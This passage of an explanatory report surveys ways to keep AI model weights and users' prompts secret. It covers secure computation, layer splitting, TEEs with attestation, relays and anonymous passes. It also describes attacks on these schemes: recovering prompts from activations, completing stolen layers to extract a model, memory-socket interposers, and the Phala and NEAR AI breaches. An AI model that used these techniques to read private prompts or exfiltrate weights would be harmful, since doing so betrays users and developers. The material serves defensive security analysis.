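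Training is further behind. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits within five hours, and fine-tuned an image classifier with 23 million weights within eight. A model with a trillion weights is more than 40,000 times larger. *Pencil* protects the owners of training data even if the parties collude, but it gives the model's owner the updated weights after every step. If the owner receives them on a rented machine, the machine's operator can read them. Other systems keep the weights in shares throughout training, but in most of them any two servers that collude can read everything.

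### Faster cables and neighbouring buildings

Some of this slowness comes from distance and from software written for slow networks. To find out how much, Liu and colleagues connected two servers directly by cable and had them multiply a 1,024-by-1,024 table of numbers by a list of 1,024 numbers, with one server supplying the table and the other the list. They ran this in two widely used MPC programs, first over a 10-gigabit connection and then over a 200-gigabit one.

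The faster connection by itself changed little. The larger gains came after Liu and colleagues rewrote the software so that the network card writes directly to the other machine's memory without involving the operating system. Together with other improvements, this made garbled circuits about 4.5 times faster. The same technique at first made secret sharing about four times slower, because they had tuned it to send large batches, whereas secret sharing sends many small messages and waits for each. After they redesigned it to deliver each message as soon as possible, secret sharing ran about ten times faster than it had originally.

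The researchers estimate that moving from a distant network to a local one, and making good use of it, could make MPC up to a thousand times faster. They measured only one of the three factors of ten in that estimate. Another comes from earlier comparisons of local and distant networks, and the third from running on many processor cores at once, which they had not yet tried. The estimate does not apply directly to the language-model figures above, because PUMA's already come from a fast local network. Even if PUMA became a hundred times faster, it would still take about 16 seconds per token for a model with 70 billion weights.

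A fast local network normally means one building and one owner, which defeats the purpose. Two accounts at the same cloud provider don't help, in their view, since one dishonest employee could read the memory of both. Liu and colleagues therefore propose three ways to put separate organisations close together:

- Large cloud companies could build small data centres in different buildings on the same city block, each with its own staff and locks. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits a second costs about $500, and light crosses 200 metres of fibre in about a microsecond.
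- The same companies could rent out this arrangement. A hospital or bank would send one share of its data to each provider, and only the providers would exchange the much larger traffic of the computation.
- Organisations could put their own servers in a colocation centre, a building whose owner supplies space, power and cables but does not run the machines.

Liu and colleagues knew of no companies offering the second arrangement. They expect providers not to collude because exposure would ruin their reputations, but this deterrent is weaker if two providers think nobody would find out. The third arrangement is possible today, but the building's owner can physically reach everyone's servers. They suggest guards, or cages that wipe the memory or cut the power when someone opens them. Nobody has yet built such cages for this purpose. Neighbouring sites are also usually under the same government.

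### Giving each provider some of the layers

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, at the AI company DeepMind, considered MPC far too slow for training large networks and looked for something cheaper. In their proposal Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest. At each training step:

1. Alice runs an example through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations.
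2. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the answer with the right one and calculates the corrections to his weights.
3. Bob sends Alice the gradients she needs to correct hers.

Both do ordinary arithmetic on readable numbers, so there is almost no extra cost beyond sending the activations. Neither can use the model without the other, which gives each of them a veto. But nothing prevents Bob from training a new first layer to replace Alice's. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem: given all the training data and some of the weights, how much training does it take to recover the original performance? They measure its hardness as

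hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ cost of first reaching that performance,

using the cheapest method of retraining available. A hardness of 1 means that the stolen layers save the thief nothing. A hardness near 0 means that the split barely protects the model.

Martic and colleagues tested this by training networks, wiping one part of each and training again. Two of the networks were image classifiers, and the others learned to play video games by trial and error. Both classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover their full performance, but often much less to recover most of it. The number of missing weights made little difference. The game-playing networks were harder to complete, because a network with a missing layer plays badly and no longer produces useful experience. One type recovered much faster when it was allowed to keep its records of earlier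 games.

The 40% figure is for the best attack they tried, and they warn that much faster ones probably exist. A real attacker may also have access to recorded activations, which are examples of what the missing layers produce. Their networks were tiny by today's standards and none was a language model, so the figure may not hold for one. Even if it does, 40% of the training cost would not deter every thief, because a rival company that can afford to train its own model would still save 60%.

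### Reading prompts from activations

Splitting the layers does even less for the user's privacy. The provider with the first layers receives the prompt as text, and the provider with the last layers produces the answer. A provider in the middle receives only activations. These long lists of decimals look meaningless, but they contain most of what was in the prompt, because the later layers need it to answer.

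If the middle provider knows the earlier layers, perhaps because the model is a modified version of a public one, it can work out the prompt from the activations it receives. In most language models, a word's activations do not depend on the words after it. The provider can therefore run every word in the model's vocabulary through the early layers, find the one that produces the first activations it received, and repeat the process for each later word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of 1,000 words, this takes at most 100 million trials, which is easy for a company with a data centre. A provider that does not know the early layers can send its own prompts through the service and train a program to translate activations back into text.

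Das and colleagues report that attackers have broken such schemes in practice. One attack published in 2026 reconstructed inputs from the activations passed between the parties. Another recovered weights that their owners had shuffled to disguise them, so disguises that need little computation do not reliably make these schemes secure. A user could run the first and last layers on their own machine and leave only the middle layers to the providers, but would then hold part of the model and still send out activations.

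### Blocks that stop fitting together

Training a model on several providers' machines does not necessarily divide the model among them. In ordinary data-parallel training, each participant, or group of machines, holds the full model and works on different examples, and they then combine their corrections. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that this exposes the model to every participant. Other systems give each participant only a block of layers. One of these, Petals, runs a 70-billion-weight model at up to six tokens a second, hundreds of times faster than the projection for SIGMA. But a participant who repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names can collect the blocks one at a time.

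Long and colleagues work for Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to train models together and share the income from them. Their solution is to keep changing the blocks so that pieces from different times do not fit. It resembles the refreshing of key shares, and it is easiest to see with a model whose two blocks each multiply by a single number:

| | First block multiplies by | Second block multiplies by | Whole model multiplies by |
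|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| After a change of 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| After a further change of 4 | 24 | 0.625 | 15 |

At each change, one participant picks a random number, multiplies its own block by it and tells its neighbour the number. The neighbour divides its own block by that number, and both then delete it. A thief who took the first block at the start and the second block at the end has 3 × 0.625 = 1.875, which is useless without the product of all the random numbers used in between, here 8.

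In a real model the random number is a large matrix, 2,048 by 2,048 in one test, and dividing means multiplying by the matrix's inverse. Most of the matrices are orthogonal, so they work like rotations and don't change the overall size of the numbers. The thief cannot reasonably guess such a matrix. But he does know the latest change, because the participant he replaced needed it, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they get a block.

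Modern language models also have skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer and add them back in afterwards. Because of these connections, each block has to match the blocks on both sides, and a thief needs every block from within three consecutive changes.

The changes add little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, a model with a billion weights took about 3% longer to answer and used 10% more memory. Training took 1.6% longer. After 10,000 changes, the model's predictions were almost exactly as good as before, provided the participants kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. Without that copy, rounding errors eventually ruined models that ran at the lower precision common in practice. Training works only with some methods of applying corrections to the weights. Adam, a very common method, doesn't work because it stores the squares of past gradients, and squaring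 removes the signs that the system needs to adjust them.

How well this protects a model depends on the thief's share of the machines. Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a thief collects every block, assuming the system assigns the blocks at random at every step. For a model in 20 blocks with ten copies of each, a thief with 0.1% of the machines has less than one chance in a billion billion over a million steps, or about a year. By the same formula, a thief with 3% of the machines would succeed in about ten days. In practice, participants would keep their blocks for longer, which makes theft harder, but the method still depends on no attacker having more than a very small share of the machines.

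That is a poor match for a developer who rents from three or four large clouds, each of which would permanently hold a large share. If all the clouds colluded, their blocks would fit together at any moment. The changes would still help against an outsider who broke into the clouds one at a time.

Long and colleagues consider two ways of making mismatched blocks fit. The first uses activations. If the same input goes through the first block before and after the changes, and the results are 3 and 24, the missing factor is 24 ÷ 3 = 8. With enough recorded activations, the calculation also works for large tables, and it takes almost no computation compared with training. Long and colleagues argue that the attack is impractical because it needs identical inputs at both times, which the system can prevent. But anyone can send the same prompt twice to a model that serves the public, so the model's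 safety would depend on the system reliably preventing identical inputs.

The second attack is to put the mismatched blocks together and train the result until it works, which is model completion with every piece present but scrambled. At first the stitched model did no better than one with random weights. It needed at least 60% of the computing that training from scratch would have taken to reach the target for predicting text. Like the 40% of Martic and colleagues, this is the lowest figure among the attacks tried, not a proven minimum. Pluralis' goal, stated in its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, is that extracting a model should take more computing than training it, and 60% falls short of that.

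All these tests ran in simulation on single machines, with no real network between participants, and did not include attacks that infer secrets from timing. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can properly examine a model for dangerous behaviour if nobody can put it together, and that the authorities would find such a model hard to shut down. A developer who trained the model before dividing it could keep a complete copy for testing, but would then have to protect that copy.

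### What the answers give away

Neither method hides the answers from the customer, who can collect enough of them to train an imitation of the model. Long and colleagues note that in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and others used queries alone to extract the projection layer of commercial language models, the part that turns internal numbers into scores for each possible word. Answers can also show whether a particular document was in the training data. Nawaz and colleagues say that secure computation alone cannot prevent such attacks, because they use the results the system is meant to return.

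Under MPC, the providers usually see the model's structure and the length of the prompt. They can also count the tokens in the answer but can't read them. In a divided network, the last provider reads the whole answer.

Developers normally respond to copying and misuse by monitoring customers' prompts and cutting off suspicious customers. With a divided network, the first provider can do this because it sees the prompts. Under MPC no provider sees them, so a developer who wants to block requests such as those for help with a cyberattack has to run the filter in shares too, and pay the same rates for it as for the model.

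## Confidential hardware and the parties it relies on

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets one provider run a whole model at close to normal speed while keeping its own administrators out. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps the key in registers that no software can read, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. Prompts are readable inside the TEE, so a filter for dangerous requests can run there at ordinary cost. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services this way. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach.

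### One request, from start-up to answer

Intel's SGX, one of the three designs Signal used, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so companies can move existing software into a TEE without rewriting it.

The protection starts when the machine does. Before each piece of software runs, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. It then combines the fingerprint with a number already in a special register:

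new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next piece)

Software can add to the register only in this way and can't set its value directly. If the host substitutes an altered operating system, that system's fingerprint is in the register before the system starts running, and the system can't remove it. The register's final value is the machine's measurement.

A user's prompt then goes through these steps:

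1. The software in the TEE creates a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. The private key never leaves the TEE.
2. The user's app sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement, the version of its firmware (the chip's built-in software) and the TEE's public key. This signed report is the attestation.
3. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, has an identity key of its own and signs a report about its own firmware. The TEE attaches this to the processor's report.
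4. The app checks that both signatures come from genuine chips, using certificates from the chip makers. It compares the measurement with the fingerprint that the software's author has published, and stops if they differ.
5. The app encrypts the prompt with the TEE's public key and includes a key for the reply. The host, and any reseller in between, passes on data it cannot read.
6. In the TEE, a program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model server, the program that runs the model. The prompt is encrypted again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts it in its own protected memory.
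7. The answer comes back the same way, encrypted with the user's reply key.

Several of these steps are easy to get slightly wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two mistakes that the security firm found and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, then corrected. The first involved old AMD firmware. Researchers had already published ways to extract keys from earlier versions, so a genuine chip with outdated firmware was not safe. The WhatsApp app now reads the firmware version from a certificate signed by AMD and refuses machines below a minimum version. The second mistake was leaving out a random number in step 2. Without it or a timestamp, the app could not distinguish a new report from an old one, which would have helped an attacker who had already broken into a machine.

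Miller describes a problem with the reply key at Venice, a company that resells protected AI services. In the format Venice uses, the reply key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. A researcher who goes by KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers, even if every chip worked properly and every attestation was true.

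### Releasing weights to a host nobody trusts

A developer can use the same method to protect its weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host, and a key service keeps the file key. When a TEE starts, it sends its attestation to the key service. The service compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. If it finds a match, it encrypts the file key with the TEE's public key and sends it to the TEE. The host carries the messages and stores the weights but can't decrypt either.

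Custodians of a divided key can also use this attested key release to give the key to a particular program without the host's administrators ever holding it.

The weights still have to reach the GPU. In one design, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the main processor forwards encrypted data that it can't read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so both chips have to be secure. A GPU with no protection of its own can also be attached to the processor's TEE as an extension. In every design, engineers' usual tools for copying a chip's memory or measuring its activity have to be turned off, because they would expose the weights.

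Developers are in a better position than users because they wrote or chose the program and know what its fingerprint stands for. A user who checks the fingerprint learns only that the published program is running, and must trust that someone has read its code. Gloria Z points out that a program that sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality without breaking any of the hardware's encryption.

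If the host runs the key service, an administrator who can edit the list of approved programs can add one that writes the weights to an ordinary disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest restricting operators' access to the control plane, the administrative tools that can copy a service or change its security rules. But such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. Having an outside custodian hold the list is a stronger safeguard, and having several custodians hold it under a threshold rule is stronger still.

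Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer of models with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights in protected hardware from the first day of training, so that not even its own staff can access them directly.

### Models that need many chips

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with built-in TEE support, normally has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take at least 25 of them, or four servers with eight GPUs each. Every processor and GPU in the group needs its own attestation, and the verifier also has to know that the attested chips are the ones connected to each other. Otherwise the host could add an unprotected GPU to the group and read whatever that GPU receives.

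The connections between GPUs also need protection, because the activations they carry can reveal prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these connections out of their guide and treat the GPUs as one device. NVIDIA has since built encryption for these connections into its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, but traffic between servers must be encrypted too.

Training adds more difficulties. A run may use thousands of GPUs for months, and some will fail. Each replacement has to pass attestation before it gets any weights. The TEEs must encrypt every checkpoint before saving it, with a key that only approved software can obtain. Fixing a bug in the training program changes its fingerprint, so somebody has to approve the new version before the run can continue.

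Checkpoints also let the operator repeat a calculation from an earlier state. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a system that Google designed to train models and calculate statistics on data from people's phones. The system adds random noise to each result so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. In a rollback attack, the operator returns the system to an earlier state and runs the calculation again. In a forking attack, the operator starts several copies from the same state and runs each independently. Either way, the operator can average the results to remove the noise. Even if the noise were the same every time, the operator could run the calculation once with a person's data and once without, then compare the totals. If they were 100 and 93, that person contributed 7.

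Google's defence is a ledger, a long-lived service in its own TEE that holds the keys to the uploaded data and records how the data has been used. Each phone attaches a list of permitted calculations to its upload, and the ledger releases the key only for those. As with Signal's count of PIN guesses, the hard part is making sure the operator cannot reset the record.

### What each party can do alone

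A TEE in a rented data centre divides trust among at least four parties, and they can let the user down in different ways.

| Party | What it contributes | What can go wrong if it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the isolation and certifies each chip's key | It could certify a fake chip, but would still need a way to get prompts sent there |
| Host | Runs the machines | It can stop the service, watch the size and timing of messages, and open the server |
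| Software author | Writes the program that reads the prompts | A flaw or hidden leak exposes prompts even though the attestation is correct |
| Verifier | Checks the attestation, usually in the user's app | A careless check lets the host substitute a different program or an unprotected machine |

One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon designs Nitro, its system for protected computing, and runs the data centres that use it. A customer who distrusts Amazon therefore gains little from a statement signed by Amazon's hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified Nitro's restrictions on operators. This helps, but it protects the customer in a different way than a separate chip maker would.

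Eichner and colleagues make the best case for relying on this division. They treat the hardware maker as one side and everyone else, including the software's author, its operator and the data centre, as the other. They argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as specified or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. A dishonest operator can't read anything while the hardware works, and a hardware flaw does no harm until a dishonest operator exploits it. If somebody changes the program to leak data, outsiders can detect the change because the program's measurement no longer matches the expected value.

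The argument is sound for some failures. A chip maker that leaks its signing key has not thereby leaked any prompts, because they go to the host. But the benefit depends on how closely the failures are connected:

chance of a leak = chance that the platform is dishonest × chance that the hardware fails when it is

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both happen is 0.01%. But a dishonest host with the skill to break the chips in its own building doesn't need a second party. If it can defeat the hardware in half of its attempts, the chance is 1% × 50% = 0.5%, fifty times higher.

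Eichner and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that the data centre's operator has direct access to the processor and memory. They exclude physical attacks because these require a "very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. They also exclude flaws in the processor or in the software inside the TEE, and attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use. They hope to cover some of these cases later by combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation. Their claim is reasonable within those limits, but the excluded cases include the ones that a customer worried about the host has most reason to fear.

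### Attacks through the memory socket

Physical attacks cost less than Google's researchers had assumed. In the autumn of 2025, academic groups published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. All three require the attacker to open the server and have administrator rights on it.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Chips affected | Effect |
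|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Gets past the memory encryption |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Recovers a chip's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Recovers attestation keys from current servers |

Intel and AMD replied that their products' security promises do not cover physical attacks of this kind. This is consistent with their earlier statements, but many services advertise these chips as protection against the host, which has physical access to the hardware.

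A fourth attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in DDRop, an attacker who controls the server uses a DDR5 interposer to replay stale encrypted data. The attacker could then reset a count of wrong guesses, the danger Signal guarded against, without knowing the encryption key. DDRop affects Intel's TDX and its server version of SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP, so customers could not have avoided it by choosing one manufacturer over the other.

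Stolen attestation keys have wider effects than stolen memory. Someone who extracts the key from one genuine chip can sign reports for a machine with no protection at all, and an app that trusts any genuine chip will accept them. The attacker still has to get users' prompts sent to that machine, which is easy for a host and much harder for an outsider. Forged reports also undermine protected GPUs, because the GPU's report reaches the user through software that the processor is supposed to attest. A verifier can limit the damage by accepting only chips from a list of machines in known, guarded data centres, though it then relies on whoever compiled the list.

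The host's technicians can tamper with a server more easily than a burglar, who would need to get into the building, find the right machine, open it and leave unnoticed. The technicians open servers as part of their job and already have administrator rights. They can fit an interposer before the machine goes into service, and they control the cameras and maintenance records that might expose them. The customer, who may be on another continent, sees only the attestation, which does not show what is in the memory socket.

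Physical attacks matter for anyone who wants to protect model weights against governments. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-backed groups to the most capable countries. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires TEEs used at these levels to run audited and signed code, generate and store a key internally, and be protected against physical attacks. Processors whose protections fail when someone inserts a circuit board under the memory do not seem to meet the last condition by themselves. Guards, locked cages and tamper alarms can provide some of the missing protection, but the host usually employs the guards.

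### What went wrong at Phala and NEAR AI

Two providers that run open models in TEEs and advertise that they cannot read their customers' prompts reported breaches in November 2026. Neither lost data to a physical attack.

An intruder got into a Phala server that handled requests to certain DeepSeek models on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, according to IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*. Miller, who cites Phala's detailed incident report, writes that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which programmers use to skip protections while testing software. The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

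The warning signs were public. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that checks providers' attestations every day, had put Phala in its lowest category by May 2026 because Phala failed the test for backdoors and debug paths. The site may not have found the same setting the intruder later used, but the attestations gave outsiders enough information to object months before the breach. Those outsiders could not make Phala fix the problem or make customers stop sending prompts. Miller notes that OpenRouter was sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November.

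Phala had already had a different breach that year. By Phala's account, on 31 May an attacker used a bug in its management interface to change customers' protected virtual machines, then pushed a malicious start-up script to many of them. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala's monitoring did. In a separate notice, Phala told those affected to replace the machines and treat the secrets stored on them as compromised, even though they had been encrypted. The script ran before the customer's program started, presumably where it could read those secrets after decryption. If an outsider can choose what runs in encrypted memory, the encryption offers little protection unless something checks the new measurement before releasing the keys.

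NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that its TEE was on and working when an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open source program that ran the models inside the TEE. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as one server processed them. From that server the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also gained access to 18 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their owners) and their chat histories. The agents were on an older system outside the TEE.

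Miller traces the cause to two mistakes. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can execute incoming data as code. It is supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. The second mistake, a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach one of SGLang's administrative functions. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the rest.

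The measurement would have matched the published software throughout, because the published software contained the flaw. Attestation records what a machine loaded when it started, and code injected later does not change that record. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside. One party's mistakes were enough to let the attacker in, even though the host had stayed honest and the chips had not failed. The website that put Phala in its lowest category had ranked NEAR AI higher, partly because NEAR AI published every change to its software's fingerprints. Those published changes helped outsiders work out what had happened but did not prevent the attack.

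We can't tell from these two cases whether TEEs make providers safer on average. Miller estimates that TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of the tokens OpenRouter handles, so they are overrepresented among the reported breaches, but few breaches have been reported. TEE providers also publish more about their systems than ordinary hosts do, which makes their mistakes easier to find. An intruder who got into an ordinary model server could have read prompts without a bypass mode or a flaw in SGLang.

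### Chips from several makers

Whether using several chip makers reduces dependence on any one of them depends on how the chips are combined. A typical protected server has a processor from Intel or AMD and a GPU from NVIDIA. Both chips handle the prompt, so a failure in either can expose it, and the second manufacturer is one more company to trust.

The same is true when a developer puts full copies of a model on Intel machines in one cloud and AMD machines in another. If each design has a 5% chance of a serious break in a given year, and the breaks are independent, there is a 9.75% chance of at least one break, and a thief needs only one. After a break, the developer can shut down the affected machines and keep serving from the others, but by then a thief may have copied the weights.

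The risk falls only if an attacker has to break every design. If two designs each have a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, and the breaks are independent, the chance of both being broken that year is 0.25%. Signal's recovery system worked this way. AI developers can do the same for a key split among custodians by keeping each share in a different manufacturer's TEE. They can't easily do it for the running model, because the weights have to be together in the memory of the machines that do the arithmetic. Running the model in shares, with each share in a different type of TEE, would remove that weakness, but each word would take many seconds or minutes to produce.

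The 0.25% is optimistic even for keys. DDRop works against both Intel's and AMD's designs, so a host with both kinds of machine would need to master only one technique to attack them. Using different manufacturers gives better protection when different hosts run the machines, because an attacker then has to get into several buildings or find dishonest staff in each. If every custodian runs the same software inside its TEE, a flaw like the one in SGLang could compromise all the TEEs, whoever made the chips.

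## AI services that divide roles among companies

A TEE can stop a host from reading a prompt, but the host can still see which internet address sent it. Apple, Google and Meta therefore put a relay run by another company between the user and their AI servers. The relay's operator can see who sent each request but can't read it, and forwards it without the user's address to the AI service, which can read it.

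### How a relay separates senders from their words

Apple and Meta use a standard called Oblivious HTTP, which works like this:

1. The user's app gets the service's public key and uses it to encrypt the prompt, along with a key for the reply.
2. The app sends the encrypted prompt to the relay.
3. The relay removes the user's address and forwards the rest from its own address.
4. The service decrypts the prompt, produces an answer and encrypts it with the reply key.
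5. The relay passes the encrypted answer back to the user.

The relay has the addresses, the service has the text, and both have the times and message sizes. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares private AI services and proposes an open design for one, notes that an attacker has to break into both the relay and the service to link a question to an address.

The two companies can do the same by combining their records. Suppose the relay recorded 4,812 bytes from a certain home at 10:14:07.31, and the service recorded a 4,812-byte question about a cancer diagnosis a moment later. The two entries almost certainly belong together. Even a busy relay does little to hide who sent a request. If it forwards 1,000 requests a second, about ten pass through in any hundredth of a second. If message sizes fall evenly into 100 groups, the chance that none of the other nine requests has the same size is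 0.99⁹, or 91%. Padding every message to a standard size would help, and so would sending messages in batches, but batching delays the answers.

Anyone watching the network on both sides of the relay can match the times and sizes of incoming and outgoing traffic without help from either company. They can then learn who uses the service and when, but not what users ask. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed Google's service, found a timing leak in the relay system that could be used to identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people's requests mix together.

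The service can also cheat alone by giving each user a different public key in step 1 and then recognising users by their keys. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's service did not prevent this, although the standard requires a safeguard against it. Apple publishes its keys in a public log, where a key made for one person would stand out.

The prompt itself often identifies the sender. Chat apps usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so a name at the bottom of one letter links everything the user wrote before it to that name.

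### Passes that carry no name

A service must verify that a request comes from a genuine customer, but an account number would reveal the identity that the relay is meant to hide. Apple therefore uses blind signatures, which let it sign a pass without seeing it. In a toy version that works modulo 33, Apple signs by raising a number to the seventh power and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and comparing the result with the number on the pass.

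1. The phone chooses 5 as its pass and 2 as a random disguise. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to Apple with its account details.
2. Apple checks the account, raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the result, 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14.
4. Later, the phone sends 5 and 14 through the relay. The service calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the pass is valid.

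Apple saw 7 and 28 next to the account, and 5 and 14 next to the prompt. It can't connect the two pairs, because other passes with different disguises would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret power.

Google and Meta also use anonymous passes. Apple's passes carry eight bits of fraud data whose meaning Apple has not disclosed. Eight bits are enough to sort users into 256 groups, although Apple processes them only inside its protected servers. Anonymous passes are also attractive to thieves because anyone who holds one can use it. *OpenPcc* cites a 2026 attack that steals passes from Apple Intelligence.

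### Apple, Google, Meta and an open design

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designs the chips, owns the servers, writes their operating system and runs the authority that certifies each machine. It publishes the servers' software in a transparency log, and a phone sends prompts only to servers running software listed in that log. Outsiders can inspect the published programs but can't rebuild them, because Apple has released only part of the source code.

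Apple also does more than most hosts to detect physical tampering. It X-rays circuit boards during manufacture, compares the scans with reference images, and repeats the check on a sample of servers in use. Apple says an outside observer monitors the checks on new servers before they go into service.

The relay adds some protection if a server is compromised, because it hides the user's identity from the Apple system that chooses servers. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 1,000. If a person sends 20 requests a day, about seven a year would reach that server. The attacker could read those seven but would not know who sent them unless the text revealed it. If Apple and the relay's operator worked together, they could direct all of one person's requests to that server.

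Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether the company that runs the service is separate from the company that vouches for its hardware. Its text says Google does both, but its comparison table gives Google the top rating for separation. The text is more accurate, because prompts have to pass through the TPUs, which AMD cannot vouch for. Google has not released the service's programs or their source code, so outsiders depend on the auditors it hires.

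Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users run AI on their messages, for example to summarise them. The main processors come from AMD and the GPUs from NVIDIA, so Meta does not certify its own chips. Phones check the servers' measurements against a record kept by another company. The weak point is checking that a program was built from its source code. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source and get a program with the same fingerprint. Meta did not have one when Trail of Bits audited the service. Trail of Bits rated this a serious flaw because changing a single instruction could create a back door. Meta has since made some progress, but outsiders still can't fully reproduce its programs.

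*OpenPcc* describes a prototype designed to avoid these weaknesses using hardware anybody can buy. It divides the work among four parties: the service provider, the user, the makers of the protected chips, and the public or an auditor. The user's app checks a combined attestation of the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU before it sends a prompt. Anyone can rebuild the software from its source. In tests with a model of eight billion weights, the design added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware itself. Caching the signed statements reduced attestation time to a few milliseconds per request.

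In the table, an asterisk marks a role that looks separate but belongs to the company running the service.

| Role | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the machines | Apple | Google | Meta | The service provider, or a cloud it rents from |
| Certifies the chips | Apple* | AMD for processors, Google* for AI chips | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
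| Runs the relay | Outside companies | Outside companies | An outside company | An outside company |
| Keeps the log of software | Apple* | No programs published for inspection | An outside company | The public or an auditor |
| Reviews the code | Outside researchers, with part of the source | Auditors hired by Google | Auditors hired by Meta | Anyone, with all of the source |
| Can change the software | Apple* | Google* | Meta* | The service provider* |

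The relay is the only role that all four designs assign to an outside company. It is also the easiest to outsource, because a relay needs no AI chips and never handles readable prompts.

### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

The same secrecy protects customers who misuse a model. A filter inside a TEE can catch an obviously dangerous request, but some misuse can only be detected across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may indicate a cyberattack. To detect this, the safety system has to retain information from the first conversation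 until the second.

Anthropic's solution was to keep business customers' data for 30 days, starting with its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Some use credentials stolen from honest companies, which makes them hard to spot without watching for unusual traffic. Anthropic also says that it has never trained on business data without permission and that training was not the reason for the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The reported restrictions by Nvidia and other large customers suggest that the rule did hurt Anthropic's business, which makes the safety explanation more believable.

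The customers had good reasons too. Law firms, banks and drug companies work under rules about who may see privileged documents, market-moving information or reports of side effects. Even a careful, well-meaning reviewer at Anthropic would be unauthorised to read them. A store of prompts also attracts thieves, as it did at Together AI, and courts can order a company to hand over whatever it keeps.

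OpenAI previewed a different solution, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers keep stored conversations on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI's staff don't see the content even when the system flags it. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that the rollout began in September. It covers eligible businesses, not people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

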